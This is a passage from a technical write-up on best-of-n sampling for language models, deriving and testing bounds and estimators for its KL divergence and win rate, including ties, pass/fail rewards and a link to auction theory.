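The 1 in the last bracket contributes nothing, because g and w have the same total area. The remaining part, ∫ (g − w) log w dt, is at least zero, because g builds up its surplus over w at small t, where log w is largest. The first integral on the left is log n − (n−1)/n, and the second is the rule's KL divergence. Hence

KL(any such rule ‖ reference) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

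Balasundaram and Rameshwar apply the same two tools to a narrower question. They compare best-of-n with a policy that gives the i-th of d equally likely answers a probability proportional to i^(n−1). They show that best-of-n majorizes this policy, so best-of-n has at least as large a divergence.

Suppose a rater sees two draws of the coin and, when they differ, picks heads 80% of the time. The policy then returns heads with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and its divergence is 0.046 nats. With a perfect rater the divergence is 0.131 nats, and the formula gives 0.193.

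Noise doesn't always reduce the divergence. In the earlier example with a plain answer of probability 0.8 and a better one of probability 0.2, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.069 nats. A rule that always prefers the plain answer returns it with probability 0.96 and has a divergence of 0.111 nats. A confused rater could therefore move the output distribution further from the reference policy than an accurate one would. No rule based on two draws can exceed 0.111 nats here, because the probability of the plain answer must stay between 0.64 and 0.96, and the divergence is largest at one of those ends.

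Extending the win-rate bound to other rules for choosing among the n draws needs no calculus. For any reward used to judge wins, returning the draw with the highest reward gives the highest win rate of any such rule. That win rate is at most n/(n+1), so no other rule can exceed n/(n+1).

Earlier work on general selection rules contains a weaker KL bound. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) proves that no selection rule can multiply the probability of an outcome by more than n, which implies only that the KL divergence is at most log n. *ExpBoN* (2026) studies a rule that adds exponential noise to the scores before choosing the highest. Its KL bound is the smaller of log n and Δ²/(2λ²), where Δ is the range of the rewards and λ sets the amount of noise. The majorization argument improves the log n term to log n − (n−1)/n. With two draws and Δ equal to λ, this lowers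 the bound from 0.5 to 0.193 nats. With very heavy noise, Δ²/(2λ²) is smaller than both log n and log n − (n−1)/n, so it remains the better bound.

The same argument covers softened versions of best-of-n. For example, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes one that picks among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a scaled reward.

The argument needs a fixed limit on the number of draws. The earlier filter that accepts one answer in ten uses ten draws on average, and its divergence of 2.303 nats exceeds the 1.403 that the KL formula gives for n = 10. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the filter sometimes draws far more than ten answers. The argument also doesn't cover a rule that rewrites the winner or merges several draws into a new answer, since its output need not be one of the samples.

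### The same inequality in auctions

Economists know the inequality for sets of answers from auctions. Suppose n bidders have independent valuations from the same distribution, and at most one of them gets the item. The chance that the winner's valuation lies above some threshold can't exceed the chance that anyone's does. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) writes this as

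∫_q¹ x(t) dt ≤ (1 − qⁿ)/n,

where x(t) is the chance of winning for a bidder at percentile rank t. Multiplying by n turns the left side into the chance that the winner ranks above q, and the right side into 1 − qⁿ, the limit for a selection rule when A is the top 1 − q of answers.

*Symmetric reduced form voting* (2022) recounts that Matthews and, separately, Maskin and Riley formulated the theorem in 1984, and that the economist Kim Border characterised the feasible allocations in 1991. Border's theorem also includes the converse, that if the inequalities hold for every threshold, some auction produces those chances of winning. For sampling, this means that any policy that satisfies the inequality for every set A can be produced by some rule that chooses among n draws. The inequalities therefore describe exactly which policies selection can produce.

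*Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) states Border's condition as weak majorization because an auction may leave the item unsold, which lowers the total area under the curve. A selection rule always returns an answer, so its total area is 1 and ordinary majorization applies.

### Averages over prompts

These bounds hold for each prompt, so they also hold for the average over any set of prompts, as Beirami and colleagues note for the KL divergence. Suppose half of the prompts behave like the coin and the other half require long essays whose scores almost never tie. With n = 4, the average divergence is 0.548 nats, compared with the formula's 0.636, and the average win rate is 0.759, compared with 0.800. The formulas look moderately accurate on average, but they are almost exact for the essays, and nearly all of the error comes from the coin-like prompts.

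## Equally likely answers: how large the error is

When there are L equally likely answers, each with a different reward, the formulas are badly wrong for small L, such as a fair coin (L = 2), and become almost exact as L grows. Simple expressions give the size of the error. The *gap* below is a formula's value minus the true value.

Number the answers from 1, the worst, to L, the best. Answer i occupies the interval from (i−1)/L to i/L, so best-of-n returns it with probability

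(i/L)ⁿ − ((i−1)/L)ⁿ.

### Ten answers and ten draws

Let L = 10 and n = 10. Best-of-10 returns the top answer unless all ten draws miss it, so it returns that answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.

| Answer | Reference probability | Best-of-10 probability | Ratio | Contribution to the KL (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best | 0.1 | 0.651 | 6.51 | 1.220 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.241 | 2.41 | 0.213 |
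| Third | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.79 | −0.019 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.22 | −0.033 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | −0.015 |
| The other five | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.005 |

The contributions add up to 1.361 nats, and the KL formula gives 1.403. The adjusted ranks run from 0.95 for the best answer to 0.05 for the worst, and their average over the best-of-10 policy is a win rate of 0.901. The win-rate formula gives 0.909. Before rounding, the KL formula is too high by 0.0415 nats and the win-rate formula by 0.0082.

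Both formulas work well here, even though ten draws from ten answers nearly always include repeats. They are much less accurate at n = 100, where best-of-n almost always returns the top answer. The divergence is then 2.302 nats, just under its ceiling of log 10, while the formula gives 3.615. The win rate is 0.950, because the opponent still draws the same top answer one time in ten, while the formula gives 0.990. For L equally likely answers, the ceilings are log L for the divergence and 1 − 1/(2L) for the win rate.

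### Where the divergence levels off

Beirami and colleagues plot the true divergence for L = 10, 100, 1000 and 10,000 and observe that it saturates around n = L. The values at n = L and n = 10L show how this happens:

| L | Ceiling, log L | True KL at n = L | KL formula at n = L | True KL at n = 10L | KL formula at n = 10L |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.361 | 1.403 | 2.302 | 3.615 |
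| 100 | 4.605 | 3.574 | 3.615 | 4.605 | 5.909 |
| 1000 | 6.908 | 5.868 | 5.909 | 6.907 | 8.210 |
| 10,000 | 9.210 | 8.170 | 8.210 | 9.210 | 10.513 |

At n = L, the divergence is about one nat below its ceiling, and the formula is only 0.04 nats too high, whatever the value of L. The divergence levels off mostly between n = L and n = 5L. Beyond that it barely changes, so each doubling of n adds another 0.69 nats to the formula's error.

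The gap is nearly the same in every row because, for large L, it depends only on the ratio c = n/L. The winner is then k places below the top with probability e^(−kc) × (1 − e^(−c)). Subtracting the entropy of this distribution from log L gives the true divergence, and the gap is

log c − 1 − log(1 − e^(−c)) + c/(e^c − 1).

This comes to 0.0004 nats at c = 0.1, 0.041 at c = 1, 0.15 at c = 2 and 1.30 at c = 10.

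### Guarantees for any set of probabilities

Beirami and colleagues prove upper limits on both gaps that hold for unequal probabilities too, as long as the rewards are distinct:

KL gap ≤ 2n(n−1) × Σp²,

win-rate gap ≤ (n−1)/2 × Σp².

Here p runs over the reference probabilities of the answers, and Σp² is the chance that two reference answers are the same. This equals e^(−H₂), where H₂ = −log Σp² is the *Rényi entropy of order 2*, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. For L equally likely answers, Σp² is 1/L.

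The guarantees are easier to understand in terms of repeats. The n draws form n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability Σp², so the average number of coinciding pairs is n(n−1)/2 × Σp². The KL guarantee is four times that number, and the win-rate guarantee is that number divided by n. If repeats are rare, both formulas must be close to the exact values.

The converse is false, because the gaps can be small even when many pairs coincide. In the worked case the average number of coinciding pairs is 4.5, so the guarantees allow a KL gap of 18 nats and a win-rate gap of 0.45, but the true gaps are 430 and 55 times smaller, respectively. Both guarantees are uninformative here. The KL gap can't exceed the formula's value of 1.403, since a divergence is never negative, and the win-rate gap can't exceed 0.409, since best-of-n never wins less than half the time. For n = 10, the KL guarantee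 becomes informative only when L is at least 129.

The KL guarantee is loose mainly because of two steps in its proof. As with the coin, each answer's contribution to the gap depends on the divergence between the largest number's distribution within the answer's interval and a uniform distribution. The proof first replaces this divergence, which is an average of a logarithm, with the logarithm's largest value. It then treats every interval as if it were at the top end of the line, where the curve n·u^(n−1) is steepest, although most intervals lie where the curve is almost flat.

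Gui and colleagues multiply the steepest slope of the curve by Σp² to get a limit of n(n−1) × Σp² on the KL gap. This is half the limit of Beirami and colleagues, but it is still 9 nats in the worked case. For the win-rate gap, Gui and colleagues give a limit of n × Σp², which applies when ties count as full wins or as losses. In the worked case, the win rate is 0.951 if ties count as wins and 0.851 if they count as losses, so the formula is off by about 0.05 either way, roughly 1/(2L). Counting a tie as half a win cancels most of this error, which is why the gap is only 0.0082 under that convention.

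### The actual size of the gaps

A second-order expansion gives a much better estimate. Write f(u) = n·u^(n−1) for the curve and take one answer's interval, of length p. If p is small, the curve is nearly a straight line across the interval, with slope f′, and its height varies around the average with variance f′²p²/12. The KL gap comes from averaging x log x, whose second derivative is 1/x. To second order, the interval therefore contributes half the variance, divided by the height and multiplied by the length:

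p³ × f′²/(24f) = p³ × n(n−1)² × u^(n−3)/24.

With L equal intervals, p is 1/L and the sum over intervals is close to an integral over u from 0 to 1, divided by L². Since ∫₀¹ u^(n−3) du = 1/(n−2),

KL gap ≈ n(n−1)² / (24(n−2)L²), for n of 3 or more.

For n = 2 the integral is infinite, because the approximation fails for the worst few answers. Computing the sum directly gives an error of about (log L + 2.29)/(12L²), or 0.0038 nats at L = 10.

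The win-rate gap comes from the distance between the average position of the largest number within an interval and the interval's midpoint, m. For a straight line, ∫(u − m) f(u) du over the interval is p³f′/12. Summing over the intervals replaces f′ with the total rise of the curve, which is n:

win-rate gap ≈ n/(12L²).

For L = 10 the two estimates compare with the true gaps as follows:

| n | True KL gap | Estimate | True win-rate gap | Estimate |
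|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0415 | 0.0422 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 0.154 | 0.167 | 0.0158 | 0.0167 |
| 100 | 1.313 | 4.167 | 0.0401 | 0.0833 |

The derivation assumes that n is well below L, but the estimates are still within 2% at n = L. The estimate of the win-rate gap is exact for n = 2 and n = 3 and slightly too high for larger n, so it is also an upper bound on the gap when answers are equally likely. This is because the gap equals the error of the trapezoidal rule applied to the integral of uⁿ with L strips.

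A similar bound holds for unequal probabilities. Integration by parts turns ∫(u − m) f(u) du into ½ ∫ [(p/2)² − (u − m)²] f′(u) du, which is at most p²/8 times the increase in f across the interval. If no answer has a probability above δ, summing over the intervals shows that the win-rate gap is at most nδ²/8. In the worked case this is 0.0125, compared with the bound of 0.45 from Beirami and colleagues.

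The estimates also show that the condition for trusting the KL formula, n²δ far below 1, is stricter than it needs to be when answers are equally likely. With L = 10,000 and n = 1000, n²δ is 100 and the draws contain about 50 coinciding pairs on average. The KL guarantee allows a gap of 200 nats, but the true gap is 0.0004 nats. Nearly all of the repeats are among answers that would not be selected anyway. The gap depends on how much the curve changes across a single interval near the top, where it changes by a factor of about e^(n/L). The condition should therefore be that n/L is small, even if n²/L is large.

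Balasundaram and Rameshwar find the same dependence on L for a different divergence, between best-of-n and the policy that gives answer i a probability proportional to i^(n−1). For n of 4 or more, this divergence is about n/(8(n−2)L²), or 0.0016 nats in the worked case. The two policies coincide when rewards are continuous, so the divergence comes entirely from having finitely many answers.

### Long answers, short answers and low temperatures

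A language model's answers are not equally likely, but the uniform case gives a rough idea of when the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence matters for text. Gui and colleagues argue that it rarely does, because a model can write a vast number of responses and each one is very improbable. In practice, they therefore treat the formula as exact.

To test this, we need rough probabilities for whole answers. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's *branching factor*, the effective number of choices it has at each token (a word or piece of a word). The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token. For long outputs, the log-probability per token of a sampled answer is close to minus this entropy, so a typical answer of T tokens has a probability of about one over the branching factor to the power T.

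On a story-writing task, one model had a branching factor of 4.05 before any alignment training, 2.35 after fine-tuning on example answers and 2.17 after further training on preferences. Even at 2.17, a typical 200-token story has a probability of about 10^(−67). With n = 1000, n/L is around 10^(−64), and the gap is far too small to measure. The loose guarantee is enough to show this, provided that Σp² is anywhere near the typical probability. Gui and colleagues are therefore right about long free text.

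A model has far fewer choices at each token when it reasons about science and mathematics questions. Yang and colleagues report a branching factor of 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at temperature 0.6 and with the least likely tokens removed. A 200-token answer still has a typical probability of about 4 × 10^(−22), so the error is negligible. But a 20-token answer at the same branching factor would have only about 140 effective alternatives. If these were equally likely, the KL gap would be 0.009 nats at n = 64 and nearly 1 nat at n = 1000. To keep n/L below 0.1 with n = 1000, an answer needs about 12 tokens at a branching factor of 2.17 and 38 at 1.28. These lengths are rough, because the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, and an average over long answers may not suit short ones.

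The argument fails for one-word answers. If a model asked to name a cat chooses among ten names with equal probability, the true divergence at n = 64 is 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The error can be larger for a factual question. If a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.9, and that answer has the highest reward, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, however many answers we draw.

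Lowering the sampling temperature can also make moderately long answers a problem. For example, if a model writes 20 tokens and chooses each one independently from two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.941 and 0.059.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Branching factor | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Effective number of answers | 22,000 | 88 |
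| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.012 | 0.297 |
| Chance that two answers coincide, Σp² | 0.0004 | 0.096 |

At temperature 0.5, two sampled answers are the same almost 10% of the time, whereas two draws from 88 equally likely answers would match only 1.1% of the time. Estimates based on the branching factor are too optimistic because it describes a typical answer and doesn't account for the few very likely ones that produce most of the repeats. The effect of a very likely answer also depends on where its reward ranks, which the uniform case can't show.

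All of this assumes that different answers get different rewards, and Gui and colleagues state that they suppose the reward model is good enough for this. The assumption can fail even when every answer is very improbable. If a grader spreads its marks evenly over ten reward levels and we break ties at random, the KL divergence and win rate are those of the ten-answer example, even if every answer is a 200-token story with a probability of 10^(−67).

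## One rare best answer: estimating the divergence from samples

The divergence climbs once and then levels off when all answers are equally likely, but with uneven probabilities it can stall and climb again several times. Beirami and colleagues constructed two examples of this. In the first, the best of five answers has a probability of 10^(−4), and the other four are equally likely, at about 0.25 each. In the second, the best of 200 answers has a probability of 10^(−5), the second-best 10^(−3) and the third-best 10^(−1), and the other 197 share the rest equally.

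| n | True KL, five answers | True KL, 200 answers | KL formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.165 | 1.379 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 1.408 | 2.428 | 3.615 |
| 1000 | 1.817 | 4.570 | 5.909 |
| 10,000 | 5.674 | 7.031 | 8.210 |
| 100,000 | 9.209 | 9.161 | 10.513 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.210 | 11.512 | 12.816 |

### Why the divergence stalls

A policy that always returns the same answer has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is that answer's reference probability. In the five-answer example, 20 draws almost always include the best of the four common answers and almost never include the rare one. Best-of-20 therefore returns the best common answer more than 99% of the time, and its divergence is close to log 4, or 1.386 nats. From n = 20 to n = 100, the divergence rises by only 0.04 nats, while the KL formula's value rises by 1.57.

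The divergence next rises with the chance that the draws include the rare answer, which is 1% at n = 100, 9.5% at n = 1000 and 63% at n = 10,000. The divergence equals the average of log(1/p) over the returned answers, minus the entropy of the best-of-n policy. At n = 10,000, the rare answer contributes 5.822 to this average and the common one 0.510. The entropy is 0.658, so the divergence is 5.674 nats. Beyond n = 100,000, best-of-n returns the rare answer almost every time, and the divergence stays at log 10,000, or 9.210.

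The 200-answer example has three such levels, log 10, log 1000 and log 100,000, or 2.303, 6.908 and 11.513 nats. The divergence is 2.306 nats at n = 50 and 6.870 nats at n = 5000. The two lower plateaus are short because each answer is only 100 times rarer than the one ranked just below it. By the time best-of-n finds one of them reliably, it is starting to find the one ranked just above.

Beirami and colleagues write that the KL formula does not capture the behaviour of the divergence "at all" here. This is fair for the five-answer example, where the formula is more than three times too high at n = 1000. In the 200-answer example, the formula does not reproduce the plateaus, but it is 0.5 to 1.8 nats too high throughout the range from n = 100 to n = 1,000,000. The probabilities of the top three answers fall by a constant factor, so the true divergence also grows roughly like log n over this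 range.

The win rate also levels off. In the five-answer example, it is 0.876 at n = 100 and 0.887 at n = 1000, whereas the win-rate formula gives 0.990 and 0.999. It stays lower because the best common answer beats or ties with almost everything, but ties a quarter of the time.

### What the top answer's probability guarantees

Every answer's interval adds a non-negative amount to the KL gap, as in the coin example, so the top answer's interval alone gives a lower bound on the whole gap. Let ε be the top answer's reference probability, and let q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ be the chance that at least one of the n draws is that answer. Beirami and colleagues obtain

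KL gap ≥ q × [ log(nε/q) − (n−1)/n ] + (n−1) × (1−ε)ⁿ × log[ 1/(1−ε) ].

When nε is large, q is almost 1 and the last term almost vanishes, so the bound is close to log(nε) − 1. The published paper gives the large-n form as log(nε) plus terms that grow more slowly than log n, which include the −1. The −1 matters at practical values of n. For the coin with n = 64, log(nε) is 3.466, while the true gap is 2.481. In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Beirami and colleagues give a simpler bound that includes the −1 and holds for every n. They show that the gap is at least (1 − e^(−nε)) × log(nε) − 1, which is positive once nε exceeds about 3.

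The bound is accurate only when the top answer causes most of the error. In the five-answer example with n = 100,000, it gives 1.303 nats, which matches the true gap to three decimals. At n = 10,000 it gives 0.026 nats, but the true gap is 2.536 nats, and the common answers cause nearly all of it.

The corresponding bound for the win rate is

win-rate gap ≥ n/(n+1) × [ 1 − (1−ε)^(n+1) ] − q × (1 − ε/2).

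As n grows, both the bound and the true gap approach ε/2, because the top answer has probability ε of tying with an ordinary answer. For the coin, ε/2 is 0.25. At moderate n, the gap can be far from this limit. In the five-answer example, ε/2 is 0.00005, but the gap at n = 1000 is 0.112.

### From a loose estimate to a better bound

We usually can't compute the true divergence for a language model by listing all its answers. But we can draw n answers, keep the winner and multiply its token probabilities under the model to get its reference probability p. The winner's best-of-n probability is harder to find because it also depends on the winner's percentile rank F. Its formula contains Fⁿ, so even a small error in an estimated rank has a large effect when n is large. The estimators of Beirami and colleagues don't use the rank.

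The simplest one uses the earlier limit for any selection rule, which caps the answer's best-of-n probability at q(p) = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. Dividing by p and taking the logarithm gives an estimate,

log[ (1 − (1−p)ⁿ) / p ],

whose average over winners is at least the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues call it loose, because it is too high by (n−1)/n when every answer is very improbable. In that case q(p) is close to np, and the estimate is close to log n.

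The excess averages at most 1 nat. With distinct rewards, the winner's best-of-n probability is at least Fⁿ × q(p), so the estimate exceeds the logarithm of the true probability ratio by at most n × log(1/F). In the interval picture, F is the right-hand end of the interval that contains the largest of n uniform numbers, so F is at least as large as that number. The logarithm of that number averages −1/n, so n × log(1/F) averages at most 1. The true divergence therefore lies between the average loose estimate and 1 nat below it.

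A better bound is available if we know the top answer's probability, ε. We can compute the top answer's contribution exactly and treat all the other answers as if they never tied:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ × [ log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) × log[ (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

The first term is the integral from the continuous case, taken up to 1 − ε, where the top answer's interval begins. The second is the top answer's contribution to the divergence. Only the first term overestimates, so d_n(ε) is an upper bound on the true KL. This upper bound equals the KL formula minus the lower bound on the gap.

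For ten equally likely answers and n = 10, the first term is 0.158 and the second is 1.220, so d_n is 1.379. The true value is 1.361, and the loose estimate is 1.874.

### The practical estimator and the conjecture

The top answer's probability is generally unknown, since the n draws may not include that answer. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose computing d_n(p), where p is the probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. For large n, the returned answer is usually the top one. If all answers are equally likely, p is the same whichever one is returned, so the estimate doesn't vary.

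They prove that d_n(p) lies between 0 and the KL formula, whichever answer wins. They also conjecture that its average over winners is never below the true divergence. The 2024 version includes the estimator but not the conjecture, and leaves the estimator's theory to future work. The published version does not prove the conjecture, but reports that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments support it.

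No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since, but the conjecture is true, and a short proof follows from the same decomposition of the gap. As before, an answer whose interval runs from F⁻ to F contributes its best-of-n probability times K, the divergence from uniform within that interval. Stretching an interval doesn't change a KL divergence, so K depends only on the ratio F⁻/F. As this ratio rises towards 1, the curve n·u^(n−1) becomes flatter across the interval relative to its height, and K falls. (The steeper distribution majorizes the flatter one, so Karamata's inequality applies.)

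For an answer of probability p, the ratio F⁻/F is 1 − p/F, which is at most 1 − p. An answer with the same probability at the very top of the ranking would have a ratio of exactly 1 − p. Its value of K, which we can write as K(p), is therefore no larger than the actual K. This gives

true KL ≤ KL formula − average of K(p),

with the average taken over winners. By construction, d_n(p) is the KL formula minus q(p) × K(p). Since q(p) is at most 1, d_n(p) is at least the KL formula minus K(p), and its average is at least the true KL. Like the original conjecture, this requires distinct rewards.

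The proof also yields a sharper estimate, because the factor q(p) is unnecessary. The KL formula minus K(p) simplifies to the loose estimate with a correction:

log[ q(p)/p ] − (n−1) × [ (1−p)ⁿ/q(p) ] × log[ 1/(1−p) ].

The estimate never exceeds d_n(p), and its average is still an upper bound on the true KL. The table gives averages over winners, in nats.

| Estimate | Ten equal answers, n = 10 | Five-answer example, n = 10,000 |
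|---|---:|---:|
| True KL | 1.361 | 5.674 |
| Loose estimate with correction | 1.366 | 5.674 |
| d_n, returned answer's probability | 1.379 | 5.684 |
| d_n, top answer's probability | 1.379 | 8.185 |
| KL formula | 1.403 | 8.210 |
| Loose estimate | 1.874 | 6.042 |

In the five-answer example, d_n works much better with the returned answer's probability than with the top answer's, because it also accounts for ties among the four common answers whenever one of them wins. Using the top answer's probability amounts to assuming that these four never tie, which is badly wrong.

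### When the rare answer may or may not turn up

A single estimate can be far from these averages. In the five-answer example with n = 10,000, d_n(p) is 8.18 when best-of-n returns the rare answer and 1.39 when it returns the best common one. The standard deviation is 3.3 nats. To show this spread, Beirami and colleagues plot a *tilted* minimum and maximum, which are averages weighted toward low and high values respectively. In this example they are 2.4 and 7.7.

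Averaging over many winners helps, but slowly. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of winners, so keeping it below δ takes a number of winners proportional to 1/δ². In this example, reducing it to 0.1 nats takes about 1,075 winners, or 10.7 million draws. Beirami and colleagues state that roughly log n × log(1/δ) winners are enough, up to a constant, but that expression grows too slowly as δ shrinks, and here it equals only 21.

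A small sample may also give no sign that anything is missing. Suppose we run best-of-1000 ten times in the five-answer example. There is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 draws is the rare answer. All ten estimates are then almost exactly 1.386, so they look very precise, but the true divergence is 1.817. Beirami and colleagues suggest reusing the individual draws in a bootstrap to get better guarantees on the variance, but this can't reveal an answer that none of the draws contains. The upper-bound theorem applies to the average over all possible winners, so the average of a finite sample can still be too low.

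### Later estimators that use only rewards

All the estimators above need the winner's probability under the reference policy, and they can fail when different answers share a reward. A more recent method needs only the rewards of the draws. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probabilities based on their scaled rewards. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of these n probabilities.

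Phan and colleagues prove that the new estimate's average is at least the true KL divergence of soft best-of-n for every n. The average is also less than log 2, or 0.693 nats, above the divergence's limit as n grows. A numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be nearer 0.15 nats. The earlier bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* depends only on n, the scaling and the range of the rewards. Phan and colleagues compare the two on eight answers with four different assignments of rewards. The earlier bound is the same for all four, whereas the new estimate follows the exact divergence closely in each case. In a separate test with 1000 possible outputs, averaging over 16 batches of draws gave a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 came very close to the estimate's true average.

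Ordinary best-of-n is the limit in which the scaling of the reward grows without bound. The selection probabilities then concentrate on the highest-scoring draws. If k draws share the highest reward, each has probability 1/k, and the estimate becomes

log(n/k).

With finitely many answers and ties broken at random, the estimate's average is still an upper bound in this limit, even when different answers share a reward. The bound is not very tight, with an average of 1.951 nats for ten equal answers and n = 10, and 6.11 nats for the five-answer example and n = 10,000. Both are slightly worse than the loose estimate. If draws never tie, k is always 1 and the estimate is log n, which is nearly 1 nat above the KL formula for large n. The estimate is most useful when a model's provider doesn't disclose token probabilities, or when the scores are coarse.

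Phan and colleagues also estimate the divergence from below. For each returned answer, they repeatedly draw a fresh set of n − 1 competitors and average the probability that the answer would be selected against them. Multiplying this average by n estimates the factor by which selection changed the answer's probability. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, but converges to the correct value as the number of sets grows. The method requires many draws, and their test with 1000 possible outputs used 2000 fresh sets for each of 50,000 returned answers. It also has a problem with ordinary best-of-n, where an answer that loses to every fresh set gets an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Subtracting 1 from the average loose estimate gives a cruder lower bound without any extra draws.

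### Filters and block-by-block selection

For a filter that samples until an answer reaches a fixed reward threshold, Beirami and colleagues found an estimator whose average is exactly right. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1),

or zero if the first draw passes. For the earlier filter that accepts one answer in ten, this averages log 10. It uses neither the answers' probabilities nor the acceptance rate, only the number of attempts.

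They also extend the KL formula to *blockwise* best-of-n, which generates n candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the best and continues from there. The divergence is at most the KL formula times the average number of blocks in an answer. With n = 4 and answers of ten blocks, this limit is 6.4 nats, ten times the limit for choosing among four complete answers. For complete answers, the KL formula doesn't reach 6.4 nats until n is about 1,600.

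## Pass/fail and coarse scores: what ties do

A program either passes a unit test or fails it, so there are only two reward levels. The model may never write the same program twice, but two of its programs will often get the same reward. Such ties between different answers make both formulas wrong, however improbable each answer is. The correct values are easy to compute because they depend only on the probabilities of the reward levels.

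### From answers to reward levels

When several draws tie for the highest reward, the procedure needs a rule for choosing among them. A rule is *neutral* if it ignores the content of the tied answers, for example by choosing at random or keeping the earliest draw. The tied draws are independent samples from the reference policy that have the same reward, so the answer a neutral rule picks is distributed like any single reference sample with that reward. Selection with a neutral rule therefore changes how often each reward level occurs, but not the relative probabilities of the answers within a level.

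For a given level, let w be its reference probability, F the chance that a draw scores no higher than this level, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner lands in the level with probability

b = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ,

and every answer in the level becomes b/w times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor, and then the adjusted rank, over winners gives

KL = Σ b × log(b/w),

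win rate = Σ b × (F + F⁻)/2,

where both sums run over levels. The probabilities of individual answers have dropped out.

These are the expressions for distinct answers, with levels in place of answers. The earlier example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can therefore also describe a teacher who gives essays one of three marks. The divergence and win rate are unchanged, even if no two essays are identical. The interval argument also applies, so both formulas are still upper bounds.

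Mroueh shows that the divergence between answer distributions is at most the divergence between the corresponding reward distributions. With neutral tie-breaking, the two divergences are equal. Each answer determines its reward, and replacing answers with their rewards can't increase a divergence, so the reverse inequality also holds.

The factor b/w is largest for the top level, where it is at most 1/w. If w is the top level's probability, the divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/w) and approaches that limit as n grows, while the win rate approaches 1 − w/2. For example, if a lenient grader gives full marks to 60% of answers, the divergence cannot exceed 0.51 nats and the win rate cannot exceed 0.70, however many answers are drawn.

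### Pass or fail

With two levels, let p be the probability that an ordinary answer passes, and let Q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ be the probability that at least one of n does. The general expressions become

KL = Q × log(Q/p) + (n−1) × (1−p)ⁿ × log(1−p),

win rate = (1 − p + Q)/2.

The win rate is also 0.5 + (Q − p)/2, or one half plus half the rise in the pass rate. For p = 0.1:

| n | Chance of a pass, Q | True KL (nats) | KL formula | True win rate | Win-rate formula |
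|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.217 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 1.416 | 1.835 | 0.857 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 2.291 | 3.175 | 0.949 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 2.303 | 4.549 | 0.950 | 0.996 |

The KL formula does worst at the two ends of the table. At n = 256 the divergence has long since reached its ceiling of log 10. At n = 4, all the draws usually fail, and best-of-n then returns an ordinary failing answer. The same two problems appear if we hold n at 16 and vary p:

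| Pass probability p | Q | True KL (KL formula: 1.835) | True win rate (formula: 0.941) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.507 |
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.569 |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 1.416 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.550 |

No pass/fail reward brings the divergence at n = 16 above about 1.504 nats, which it reaches near p = 0.15.

The top row shows that looking only at the best level would be misleading. With p = 0.001, n × p is 0.016, far below 1, yet the formula is 63 times too high. Nearly all of the error comes from the failing level. Its interval starts at 0, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the largest number within it the usual density n·u^(n−1). The failing level therefore contributes exactly (1−p)ⁿ times the KL formula to the gap. For p = 0.1 and n = 16, this is 0.340 of the total 0.419 nats.

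With pass/fail rewards, we can stop at the first pass and still sample from exactly the same policy, because keeping the earliest of the tied draws is neutral. The average number of draws is then Q/p, which is 8.1 instead of 16 when p = 0.1 and n = 16. Best-of-n becomes a filter limited to n attempts. As n grows, its divergence approaches the log(1/p) of a filter with no limit on attempts, and its win rate approaches 1 − p/2, which Beirami and colleagues show is the win rate of such a filter.

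### Reading the values off pass@n

Benchmarks for code and mathematics often report *pass@n*, the probability that at least one of n attempts is correct. It equals Q if best-of-n selects with the benchmark's own check.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a collection of long command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. Because the win rate is linear in p and Q, we can insert these averages directly. With a perfect pass/fail check, best-of-5 would have a win rate of 0.5 + (0.921 − 0.831)/2 = 0.545, while the win-rate formula gives 0.833.

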